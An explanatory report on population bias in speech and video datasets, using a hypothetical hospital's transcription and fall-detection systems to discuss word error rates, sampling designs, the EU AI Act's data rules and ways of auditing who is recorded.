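# Population bias in speech and video datasets, and its effect on the safety and usefulness of AI systems

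## Population bias, and how speech and video systems learn from data

Population bias is a difference between the people recorded in a dataset and the people whom a system built on that dataset will serve or affect. The second group, called the target population, includes people who never chose to use the system. Speech recognisers, voice checks, video detectors and generators of synthetic speech and video all learn from recordings of people, so any of them can inherit this bias. For instance, a recogniser trained mostly on young adults' speech may make more mistakes with older voices.

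Published definitions of population bias differ in scope. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) uses the term when the people in the training data differ from the population the model is used on. Its example is a genetic risk model, trained mainly on people of European ancestry, that performs worse for everyone else in an ethnically diverse country. In 2022, NIST, the US standards agency, gave a wider definition that covers any systematic distortion between the people in a dataset or on a platform and a target population. The wider definition suits speech and video better because test data can leave people out as easily as training data can, and testing then won't reveal the model's errors for those people.

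A hypothetical hospital is buying one system for two jobs. The system will transcribe consultations using microphones in the consulting rooms, and it will use cameras on the wards to detect falls and call a nurse. Many of the patients are over 75. Some learned the local language as adults, some have slurred speech after a stroke (a form of dysarthria), and some walk with a frame or use a wheelchair. The target population also includes relatives, who speak in consultations, and cleaners and visitors, who pass the cameras without having agreed to be filmed. The vendor provides an average error rate for the transcripts and a detection rate for the falls, but the hospital cannot tell from either figure whose voices and whose falls the vendor tested.

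### Statistical bias and prejudice

In statistics, bias means a systematic error in a result. NIST contrasts it with random error, which may distort any single measurement but balances out on average. Suppose the vendor estimates its error rate from 100 young speakers. Chance will push the estimate up or down. Testing another 10,000 young speakers would remove nearly all of that random error, but the estimate would be just as wrong for a ward of 80-year-olds. Population bias is a property of the dataset, and it causes statistical bias in an estimate made from that dataset only if the missing people differ in a way that affects the result. A speech dataset with too few left-handed people has a population bias with respect to handedness, but it probably still yields a sound error rate.

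Neither kind of bias requires prejudice. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of data collected through smartphone apps, which under-represents older and poorer people because they are less likely to own smartphones. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 studies, uses "social bias" for systematic and unfair discrimination on grounds such as race, accent or ability. Social bias can produce population bias, as when collectors favour the prestigious variety of a language, but it can also get into a dataset that has the right mix of people.

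Suresh and Guttag illustrate that last possibility with two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, so she adds images of women until the sexes are equal in number, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it underrates women. He adds data on many more women too, but nothing changes, because the model learns from human ratings of candidates and the new ratings are as prejudiced as the old ones. More recordings can help when a dataset has too few people from a group, but they do little to correct bad labels.

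A model trained on data that matches the target population can still work poorly for some groups. Suresh and Guttag point out that if a group makes up 5% of the population, even a faithful sample will probably leave the model less robust for that group. Such a sample falls short on coverage, which is whether a dataset holds enough people of each relevant kind to learn from or test on, whatever their share of the population.

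### What the systems do

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text. Older recognisers chained a model of speech sounds, a model of how those sounds map to spelling, and a model of likely word sequences. Current ones use a single model that maps sound directly to words, as *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) describes. Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. It converts a new recording and a stored one into lists of numbers and accepts the speaker if the similarity between the lists passes a threshold. It can fail by admitting an impostor or by rejecting the rightful person, and a threshold that balances these two errors well for one population may balance them badly for another. Speech generation turns text into audio, often in a voice copied from a short reference recording.

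In video, person detection locates each person in a frame, usually by drawing a box around them. Action recognition assigns a label such as "walking" or "falling" to a stretch of video. A fall detector can combine the two by finding a person, following their body from frame to frame, and raising an alarm when the movement resembles the falls in its training data. If person detection misses a patient lying half under a blanket, the system can't classify that patient's movement. Video generation produces a clip from a written description or an image. Population bias can affect both who appears in the clip when the description doesn't specify, and how well the system renders them.

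### Where data enters a system

Developers add data in stages, and each stage can leave out different people. Pretraining comes first and usually uses the most recordings. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports about 40 million hours of speech for one pretraining stage, mostly in Chinese and English and all transcribed by machine. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes tens of millions of hours of speech from the web. At that scale, nobody selects speakers individually, and the mix of voices depends largely on who puts audio online.

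*Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes the sequence in more detail for a current recogniser from Alibaba. The developers first hid short stretches of untranscribed speech and trained a network to predict features of the hidden parts. They then trained it on transcribed speech, mainly Chinese and English, with labels from several existing recognisers. Next they joined the network to a language model and trained the combination on about 20 million hours of multilingual data, then on a smaller set of about one million hours with the languages and dialects rebalanced. To clean the smaller set, they ran another recogniser over the speech and dropped every sample with an error rate above 0.3.

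Such a filter sensibly removes bad transcripts, but if the checking recogniser fails on a speaker group (speakers who share an attribute such as dialect, age band or disability), the filter will also discard good recordings of people who may already be scarce in the data. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) also filters by recogniser error, though the model's developers added a private collection covering speakers and recording conditions that public datasets under-represent.

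Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model to its task with examples of the output the developers want. For the Alibaba recogniser, these examples span 30 languages and 16 Chinese dialectal varieties, and they mix human transcripts with machine transcripts and synthetic speech. The examples also define what counts as a correct answer, and some teach the model to delete fillers and collapse stuttering when a user asks for polished text. Developers can use later training stages to offset an earlier imbalance by reweighting the data, but only with speakers who have already been recorded. The Hy ASR 3.0 team, for example, ran a second round of pretraining with a larger share of dialect speech.

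Fine-tuning the hospital's fall detector requires labelled clips of falls. Real falls are rare and awkward to film, so a vendor might pay volunteers to act them out. A healthy 25-year-old dropping onto a mat probably moves differently from a patient sliding off the edge of a bed.

Preference data records which of two outputs people liked better, and developers use it mainly to adjust generative models. *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech generator that went through this process. The developers took human judgements on pairs of spoken takes and trained a reward model on them, that is, a model that gives each take a score *s*. The reward model treats the probability that listeners prefer take *a* to take *b* as

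σ(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The developers then trained the generator to produce takes that score well, with no other reward. The result depends on who judges the takes as well as whose voices are recorded. Suppose 90% of judges prefer a brisk delivery and 10%, perhaps people with hearing loss, prefer a slow one. The reward model fits those choices best when it scores the brisk take higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A generator trained on that score moves towards brisk speech for every listener, and the preferences of the 10% only make the gap between the scores slightly smaller. By contrast, the Alibaba team rewarded its recogniser with computed quantities such as transcription accuracy, so the population that matters there is the one in the recordings and reference transcripts.

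The last datasets used are benchmarks, the fixed test sets on which developers compare systems. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 speech recognisers on 12 datasets, with average error as a main measure. A benchmark should never be used for training, but it still shapes the product, because developers keep the versions that score well and buyers use the same scores to choose among systems.

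### Word error rate, and what an average hides

The usual score for a recogniser is word error rate (WER). It counts the words that the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted and divides by the number of words the person spoke:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a doctor dictates the eight words "the patient takes fifteen milligrams twice a day", and the recogniser returns "patient takes fifty milligrams twice in a day". It has deleted "the", substituted "fifty" for "fifteen" and inserted "in". Three errors over eight words give a WER of 37.5%. WER counts all three errors equally, although only the wrong dose could harm the patient.

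By this measure, recognisers have improved greatly. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* puts the best systems of 2005 at around 20–30% and the top system on the Open ASR Leaderboard in 2026 at about 4.4%. That 2026 system gets roughly 2% of words wrong in read speech and 5–12% in spontaneous speech. A consultation is spontaneous speech, so the hospital should expect the higher error rate even for speakers whom the training data covers well.

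An average over speakers can conceal a good deal more. Imagine a test in which 95% of the words come from a majority with a WER of 5%, and 5% come from a minority with a WER of 30%. The average is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.25%. The developer has two ways to improve it:

| | Majority WER | Minority WER | Average WER | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 30% | 6.25% | 25 points |
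| Majority improves by one point | 4% | 30% | 5.30% | 26 points |
| Minority improves by 19 points | 5% | 11% | 5.30% | 6 points |

Cutting the majority's error rate by one point lowers the average error as much as cutting the minority's by 19 points, because the majority supplies 19 times as many words. The two improvements therefore look identical on a leaderboard. If the majority's improvement is easier to achieve, a developer who watches only the average will choose it, and the group gap (the difference in error between the two groups) will widen.

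Population bias in a test also produces a wrong forecast. If the minority supplies 20% of the words spoken in the hospital, the system's average WER there will be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10%, above the advertised 6.25%. If the vendor had tested no minority speakers, it would have advertised 5%.

According to Suresh and Guttag, a standard learning algorithm minimises the expected error over its training data, so each group influences the model roughly in proportion to its share of that data. If a group is scarce in both the training and test data, training does little to reduce the model's errors on that group's speech, and those errors barely lower the benchmark score. Face analysis provides an older example. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020), drawing on an audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, notes that dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark, Adience, and 4.4%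 in another, IJB-A. A system that misclassified all of those images could still have scored 92.6% on Adience.

Population bias is one of several sources of unequal error. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) applies a later version of Suresh and Guttag's framework, which lists seven sources of bias, to voices. Two directly concern who is in the data. The sample can under-represent a group, and the benchmark population can differ from the users. The others include poorly chosen labels and modelling decisions that enlarge existing gaps, so a high error rate for a group does not prove that the group was missing from the dataset.

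### Harm, safety and value

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, distinguishes between worse performance for some groups, lost opportunities or money, and harms of portrayal such as stereotyping and erasure. It also covers damage to relations between people and to society at large. Lin and colleagues instead count worse service as a form of unfair resource distribution, and they include physical risk as another harm.

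Worse service often means extra work, as people repeat themselves, correct the transcript, or change how they talk to get a usable response. Lin and colleagues report that commercial recognisers transcribe second-language applicants less accurately, so these applicants can lose opportunities when software scores a job interview from a transcript. Their survey's example of financial harm is voice authentication, since a bank's system may lock customers out of their own accounts when their voices change with age or illness. Errors in medical dictation can put patients in physical danger by altering a drug name or dose, as can a fall detector that misses a patient on the floor. Harms of portrayal come mainly from systems that generate speech or video. A speech system can turn an accent into a caricature, and a video system might show no wheelchair users unless someone asks for them.

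Safety here concerns harm from a system's failures, and value concerns the benefit people get from it. A change can improve one while reducing the other. Suppose the hospital finds that its recogniser gets 30% of words wrong for patients with dysarthria, and switches it off for them. The system is then safer, because its errors can no longer put a false dose in their notes. But those patients also get none of its benefit, and their doctors keep typing while other doctors can look up and listen. On the ward, a detector that mistakes an unusual gait for a fall does not directly injure anyone, but nurses who answer ten false alarms a night may respond more slowly to later alarms, including real ones.

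## Deciding whom a dataset should represent

If the hospital asks whose voices the vendor tested, the vendor may answer that its test data is representative. That word has several meanings, and a dataset can fit one and not another. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on "representative sampling" in 1979 and 1980. *Statistics and language*, a chapter on how statisticians use words, counts nine common definitions in those papers.

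Some of the nine meanings of "representative" are little use to a buyer. One is unsupported praise for the data. Another is the typical case, a single example that stands for a whole group. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) shows how a typical case can leave people out, using the example of *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city as representative as possible of American life. Muncie had a growing Black population, but they excluded Black residents from their results, and many readers still took the book as a portrait of the country.

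### Miniatures and random samples

A miniature is a sample with the same proportions as the population. According to *The First Controversy*, a Statistics Canada history, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer argued for this kind of sample in 1895, after at least fifteen years of running sample surveys. Chasalow and Levy describe one survey for which he used the census to decide how many people to interview in each county. His interviewers had to visit poor and well-to-do homes as well as middle-class ones. A miniature of the hospital's patients would be good for forecasting the average error rate there, because each group would make up the same share of the test as it does of the patients.

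Even a faithful sample can include too few people from a small group, and matching on several attributes at once is also hard. Four age bands, two sexes, five first languages and three levels of speech impairment make 120 combinations. A sample of 1,000 speakers would average about eight per combination, and the rarest combinations would probably have none. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can show that a sample matches a population whose make-up is unknown. The hospital knows its patients' ages, but it probably keeps no record of their accents and has no list of visitors.

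Random sampling, which gives every member of the population a known chance of selection, avoids some of this. In the simplest design, that chance is the same for everyone, regardless of accent or illness, so on average the sample resembles the population even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Any one sample can still differ from the population by chance. If 2% of patients have dysarthria, a random sample of 100 patients has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. People can also refuse to take part, and patients who find speaking tiring may refuse more often.

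Developers commonly set aside a random portion of their own data for testing. Chasalow and Levy note that this portion represents the original dataset, which may be very different from the population the system will be used on. If a vendor recorded only young adults, its random test set will contain only young adults.

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman helped to establish stratified sampling, in which the sampler divides the population into groups and draws at random within each. People in different groups can have different chances of selection as long as the sampler knows those chances, because weights can correct for them afterwards. Neyman preferred to apply the word "representative" to the method rather than the sample. By his standard, a sample can be sound even if dysarthric speakers make up a larger share of it than of the population.

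### Coverage, equal groups and acceptable error

In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) compare coverage to Noah's Ark, because it requires at least one example of every relevant kind. A recogniser needs more examples than that to learn from. They surveyed 140 papers that introduced datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. At one conference, 61% of the papers appealed to coverage and 14% to the idea of a miniature of the population. At the other, 84% appealed to coverage and 31% to the miniature.

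They also compared the two ideas on US census records, by training simple models to predict Californians' incomes from details such as age, education and race. One model learned from a miniature of about 31,000 people, and the other from a coverage sample of the same size, which favoured people whose records were unlike most others. On other Californians, the coverage model's squared error was about 5% higher, but its predictions depended less on whether a person was White (62% of the data) or Native American (0.9%). It also beat the miniature model in 41 of 50 other places (the remaining states and Puerto Rico).

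These effects were measured on income tables, so their sizes may not carry over to speech, but the trade-off probably does. A hospital that wants to predict a system's average error on its own patients should prefer a dataset that is a miniature of that population, while a vendor selling to many hospitals with different patients should prefer one that covers the full range of patients.

Software that selects varied data doesn't necessarily select varied people. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite work on image collections in which choosing the most dissimilar pictures did not reliably improve the balance of men and women. With video from hospital wards, such a method might select clips more for differences in lighting and furniture than for differences between patients.

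Dataset papers often use "diverse" to mean something like coverage. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse, and found that only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. Some makers equated size with diversity. The researchers recommend that makers measure diversity as a social scientist would, by defining it, choosing something observable to stand for it, and checking that the measurement is reliable (repeating it gives the same answer) and valid (it captures what they defined). They cite as a good example an image dataset whose makers employed photographers across 63 countries to correct a lean towards America and Europe. A vendor that advertises "diverse accents" should likewise be able to name the accents, explain how it identified them, and give the number of speakers with each.

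A stricter rule is to make all the groups the same size. Chasalow and Levy describe a proposal by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji for "user-representative sets", which represent each distinct subgroup of users equally. Equal sizes help a tester compare groups, and in training they stop the largest group from dominating. But the makeup of the dataset then depends on how someone defines the groups. Suppose the hospital has three groups, and one is everyone who learned the local language as an adult. That group gets a third of the places. If the hospital splits that group into five by first language, the same people get five-sevenths.

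Measures of balance also don't measure how much data a dataset contains. A common one is Shannon entropy, −Σ *s*ᵢ ln *s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the share of group *i*. Shares of 80%, 18% and 2% score 0.57, and equal shares score the maximum for three groups, ln 3, or about 1.10. The score depends only on the shares, so a dataset of three people, one from each group, scores the same as one with 1,000 people from each.

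The remaining meaning of "representative" is based on results. A dataset is representative enough if a system built on it makes acceptably few errors for every group, whatever the mix of speakers. Kruskal and Mosteller list a similar meaning, a sample that is good enough for a particular purpose. For example, if a speech recogniser fails for ten patients with dysarthria, those ten are enough to refute a claim that it works for everyone, but not to show how common such failures are.

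For training data, the hospital should care most about this meaning, because errors harm patients whatever the proportions in the dataset. Some groups may need far more than an equal share of the recordings, and others less. Nobody can tell from a list of speakers whether a dataset qualifies. Someone has to decide how much error is acceptable and then test the trained system on every group, which requires a test set that covers each group well.

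### Dividing 1,000 speakers

Suppose the hospital can record 1,000 patients to test the recogniser. Of all its patients, 80% grew up with the local language and have no speech impairment, 18% learned the language as adults, and 2% have dysarthria. (For simplicity, nobody is in two groups.) A proportional test would have 800, 180 and 20 speakers from these groups, and an equal test would have about 333 from each.

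Let the true WERs be 6%, 15% and 40%. Counting every patient equally, the hospital's average is

0.80 × 6 + 0.18 × 15 + 0.02 × 40 = 8.3%.

A plain average over the proportional sample estimates this figure directly, but over the equal sample it would give about (6 + 15 + 40) / 3 = 20.3%, which is far too high. To correct this, the hospital weights each speaker by their group's share of patients divided by its share of the sample. The weights are 0.80 / 0.333 = 2.4 for the majority, 0.54 for those who learned the language as adults, and 0.06 for those with dysarthria. The weighted average is then (2.4 × 6 + 0.54 × 15 + 0.06 × 40) / 3 = 8.3%, the correct figure.

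The cost is precision. In the equal sample, 333 people do the work that 800 did before, so chance differences among them have more effect on the average. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is

SE = √( Σ *W*ᵢ² σᵢ² / *n*ᵢ ),

where *W*ᵢ is a group's share of patients, *n*ᵢ is its number of speakers, and σᵢ is its between-speaker spread, the standard deviation of error rates across individual speakers in the group. For a single group, the standard error is just σᵢ / √*n*ᵢ. If the spread is 10 points in every group, the standard errors, in percentage points, are as follows:

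| | Proportional (800, 180, 20) | Equal (333 each) | Compromise (600, 250, 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital average | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Grew up with the language | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Learned it as adults | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Dysarthria | 2.24 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

The equal sample estimates the hospital average only as precisely as a proportional sample of about 495 people would, so it wastes roughly half the recordings for that purpose. For patients with dysarthria, it cuts the standard error by three-quarters compared with the proportional sample. The compromise in the last column gets most of that benefit and barely reduces the precision of the hospital average, so it would be a sensible choice for a hospital that needs both figures.

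Assuming that error rates vary equally within every group is a simplification. If word error rates among dysarthric speakers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a sample of 20 speakers gives a standard error of 5.6 points, and a measured average of 40% could easily reflect a true average of 30% or 50%. The number of speakers a group needs therefore depends on how much its error rates vary, and a standard sample-size formula can be used to calculate it.

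Weights correct the sizes of the groups but not the choice of people within them. If all 333 speakers with dysarthria came from a clinic for mild strokes, the hospital would still know nothing about severe cases. Weights also cannot help a group with no speakers. In training, weights that restored the 80:18:2 proportions would give the majority back the influence over the model that recruiting equal groups was meant to reduce.

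### Choosing the population and the attributes

All of these calculations take the groups and their shares as given. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard advise dataset makers to begin with the purpose of the data and of the system, and the hospital's two systems have different purposes. The recogniser must work for everyone who speaks in a consultation, including relatives and interpreters. The fall detector's users are the nurses who receive its alarms, but the people it must detect are patients, so its dataset should mainly represent patients. The test data should also include cleaners and visitors, since a cleaner kneeling to reach under a bed could set off a false alarm.

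The hospital must also decide what to count. Counting patients shows how many people get poor service. Counting words better predicts how much doctors will have to correct, and it gives more weight to people with long consultations. For the fall detector's detection rate, the hospital should count falls. If a tenth of the patients have half the falls, a test that takes only a tenth of its falls from them will give a misleading rate.

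Today's records can be a poor guide to the people a system ought to serve. Chasalow and Levy describe American life insurers in the 1880s that charged Black customers the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit. The insurers justified this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources, and treated the difference in death rates as permanent. Activists answered that insurers should not use death rates from so soon after slavery to predict anyone's future, and that equal treatment was a right in any case. The hospital has a milder version of this problem. If people with severe speech impairments stay away because they can't use its telephone booking line, its records will understate how many of them need care.

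No dataset can match a population on every attribute. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to assemble a congress of all humanity, but keeps finding more attributes to represent until only the whole world would be adequate. Chasalow and Levy distinguish two reasons for choosing an attribute: it may be correlated with what the tester wants to measure, or it may matter socially or politically. The first reason applies to accent and dysarthria for the recogniser, and to walking frames and wheelchairs for the fall detector. The second can apply to ethnicity even if nobody expects a difference in results, because a difference would be unjust. Neither applies strongly to left-handedness. Some combinations of attributes should also be represented, such as patients who learned the language as adults and later had a stroke, because testing each attribute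 separately could miss their difficulties.

Whoever draws up this list has some power over the people on it, so the political sense of "representative" is relevant too. A political representative may speak for others because the representative resembles them or has useful knowledge. Chasalow and Levy trace both ideas through the history of American crop reports. From the 1860s the government relied on volunteers chosen for their good judgement of local harvests. After problems with accuracy in the 1920s, it asked farmers to report only on their own farms, and it eventually turned to random samples. The new method included farmers more systematically but gave them a smaller part in the process. Similarly, a patient whose voice is in the test set has no say in what the hospital tests or buys, and no control over the recording. To give patients with dysarthria a say, the hospital would have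 to involve them, or advocates they trust, in writing the list.

### The EU's rules on data

In the European Union, the law partly settles this question, because the EU AI Act places data duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, listed in Annex III, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I that need outside certification. A fall detector sold as a medical device could fall into the second category. The transcription system is harder to classify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act so that software used only for convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A transcription error that put the wrong dose in a patient's notes would arguably endanger health.

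Article 10 of the AI Act sets the main requirements for data. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the amended wording in its marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's intended purpose. It must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people "in relation to whom" the system is meant to be used, a broader group than "users" that seems to include the patients being filmed. The data must take account of the setting, including its geography. Several datasets together can meet the standard.

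Developers must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take measures against any they find, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. Under Article 9, they must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups.

Article 10 sets no proportions or minimum numbers. Its wording is closest to the idea of a sample that is good enough for its purpose, and the developer has a large say in that purpose. A vendor that offers its detector for all adult inpatients needs data on wheelchair users, but one that offers it only for people who walk unaided could defend a much narrower dataset. The hospital should therefore compare the stated purpose with its own patients before looking at any figures.

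Checking for bias often requires information that EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive, such as ethnic origin or health, and a note that a speaker has dysarthria is health data. The Omnibus deleted the permission that Article 10 used to contain and put a wider one in a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under six conditions:

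- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
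- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Article 4a extends this permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, such as the hospital, if the possible bias is likely to cause the kinds of harm that Article 10 lists. It does not oblige them to look for bias. The hospital could use diagnoses to measure the recogniser's errors by group, and could tell the vendor the error rates. Because of the ban on sharing, it would need another legal basis, such as the patients' explicit consent, to send the vendor the labelled recordings. The deletion rule also makes it hard to keep a permanent test set with health labels.

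The permission already applies, but the Article 10 duties have not yet started. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the duties for sensitive uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that buys a fall detector in 2027 may therefore never benefit from Article 10, and would have to write its own data requirements into the contract.

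## Finding out who is in a dataset

Once the hospital has its list of groups, it can ask the vendor who is in the datasets behind the two systems. An audit has six steps: trace the recordings to their source, read the documentation, choose the attributes to examine, get labels for them, count, and report what is still unknown. An attribute label records a person's group and is supplied by the person, an annotator or a classifier.

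### Sources and documentation

A dataset's name may not show where its recordings came from. In *Sound Check*, Agnew, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 175 audio datasets that appeared in a year of research papers. YouTube was a source for 25 of them, and 13 used LibriVox, a site where volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud. LibriSpeech, LibriTTS and LibriLight all come from LibriVox, so a vendor that lists all three may have far fewer speakers than the sum of their totals. The auditor should trace each dataset to the original recordings and count each speaker once.

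Knowing the source also helps the auditor guess who is missing. For example, volunteers who read whole books aloud probably include few people with severe dysarthria. But outsiders often can't trace a company's own data. Agnew and colleagues counted 77 proprietary datasets in the papers they reviewed, and the owners had not released 61 of them. The hospital would have to find out from the vendor where the data came from, ideally before signing a contract.

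The usual documentation is a datasheet, a standard set of questions that the makers of a dataset answer about its purpose, contents and collection. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) adds questions for speech, based on a review of 220 datasets. The new questions cover the number of speakers, hours and words of each type, how the makers defined the groups, and whether everyone used the same recording equipment. They also cover how much speech the makers collected but left out, and why. The answer could expose a filter that discards one group's recordings. If the vendor has no datasheet, the hospital can send it the questions.

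Documentation often leaves out details about who is in a dataset. None of the nine audio datasets that Agnew and colleagues examined closely had documentation of speakers' race or disability. As a substitute, they counted words such as "woman" and "Muslim" in the transcripts, but those counts measure how often people mention a group, which doesn't establish who is speaking. They also listened to samples and found background noise, wrong tags and videos of children. Listening to samples for an hour is a quick way to check whether a datasheet is accurate.

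### Three ways to obtain labels

The previous section covered which attributes to choose. The auditor should also fix the categories before counting, because broad ones can conceal a gap. A dataset with plenty of speakers "over 60" might have nobody over 80. Labels for these categories can come from three sources:

| | Accuracy | Cost | Privacy | Who sets the categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Good for age, identity and language history; less so for accent or skin tone | High, and often impossible for old recordings | People can decline, but the answers are sensitive | The speaker, if free text is allowed |
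| Annotators | Good for visible or audible traits, though annotators disagree | Rises with the number of ratings | Strangers see or hear the recordings | The auditor |
| Classifier | Can vary greatly by group and recording conditions | Low per recording | Can infer traits that people chose not to disclose | Whoever labelled its training data |

The best choice depends partly on the question being studied. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) recommends self-report for studying how a system treats people's identities, and outside judgement for studying how it responds to their appearance. The fall detector works from appearance, so an annotator's view of skin tone is more useful there than a patient's stated ethnicity. The patient is the best source for whether they learned the language as an adult.

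For very large datasets, classifiers may be the only affordable option. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used them to label perceived gender and ethnicity across a huge collection of web images. The paper warns that such labels record how people look to others and can make social norms look like objective data. It favors having future collectors ask people how they identify.

Automatic labelling can also miss people. Schumann and colleagues point out that most classifiers of this kind need another program to find the face or body first. If that program misses dark-skinned people more often than others, more of them go unlabelled, and the count understates their share of the dataset.

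### Asking about accent and disability

Self-reported accents are hard to use. Mozilla lets contributors to Common Voice, its public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud, choose an accent from a list or describe their own. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, analysed 14,822 of the English entries. After merging equivalent answers, they found 164 distinct accents, of which only 16 were on the list. About two-thirds of the descriptions were geographical, but others included "academic", "sultry" and "mild". Nobody checks the accents contributors report, though volunteers do check the transcripts.

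Even a sincere answer may be out of date. *AccentDB* (2020) gives the example of a Bengali speaker who reports a Bangla accent despite having lost it after years in Britain. Lists of accents cause a different problem when their categories are uneven. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025) notes that Common Voice has a single "African" accent. For *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), a linguist edited speakers' own descriptions, changing "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English" and replacing answers such as "fluent" with a label based on the person's history. The paper stresses that the results are "not definitive", since accent is partly a matter of identity.

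It is better to ask speakers for facts that the auditor can group later, such as where they grew up, their first language, and the age at which they learned the language of the recording. Reid and Williams similarly suggest separate questions about region, first language and strength of accent. The drawback is the risk to speakers' privacy. Reid and Williams warn that detailed accent data can also be used to build accent classifiers, which police might use to identify suspects and call centres might use to sort callers.

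Dataset developers can ask about disability as an identity ("are you disabled?"), a diagnosis, or a difficulty with some activity. Many people with impairments don't consider themselves disabled, and a diagnosis of dysarthria doesn't show whether strangers can understand the speaker. The Washington Group on Disability Statistics, a United Nations body, therefore developed questions about difficulty. Its short set covers six activities, including walking and communicating, with answers from "no difficulty" to "cannot do at all". For its two systems, the hospital could ask patients how often strangers misunderstand them and whether they use a walking frame or a wheelchair.

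"Prefer not to say" should be one of the answers, and the auditor should never count a blank as "no". Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues add that speakers must consent before anyone releases such details, because some datasets include causes of impairment and even surgical histories, which could seriously harm the speakers if misused.

### Skin tone and lighting

The Fitzpatrick scale, the older of the two main skin tone scales, has six types. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick designed it to predict how easily skin would burn under ultraviolet light, and assigned types partly by hair, eyes and history of sunburn. It began with four types, and he added two darker ones to cover more people of Asian, Indian and African heritage, but critics still consider it skewed towards light skin. The Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten tones and describes how skin looks. An annotator compares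 the person with a colour swatch for each tone and picks the closest.

Schumann and colleagues tested the Monk skin tone scale on images of 19 people, each photographed in varied lighting within a few hours. Annotators in five countries gave every image 25 ratings. For all but one of the 19 people, the median rating was within one tone of the label that Monk had approved. Annotators' judgements still differed by region. In a smaller study of professional photographers, those in India mostly gave one person a tone between 3 and 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7. The researchers advise collecting ten ratings for difficult images, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

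Lighting is the main technical difficulty. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. In extreme cases, strong light can make a person with the darkest tone, 10, look like a 3, according to *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026).

Formulas that estimate skin tone from pixels are especially vulnerable to changes in lighting. A common one is the individual typology angle, arctan((*L* − 50) / *b*), where *L* is lightness from 0 to 100 and *b* runs from blue to yellow. A larger angle means lighter skin. Skin with *L* = 55 and *b* = 18 has an angle of about 16°. If a brighter lamp raises *L* to 65 and leaves *b* unchanged, the same person's angle rises to about 40°.

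The Monk swatches also have colour problems. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) notes that the reference colours were set without calibrated lighting, and reports discrepancies between computed tones and the tones 45 volunteers chose for themselves. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) mentions criticism that the colours are inconsistent, particularly in print.

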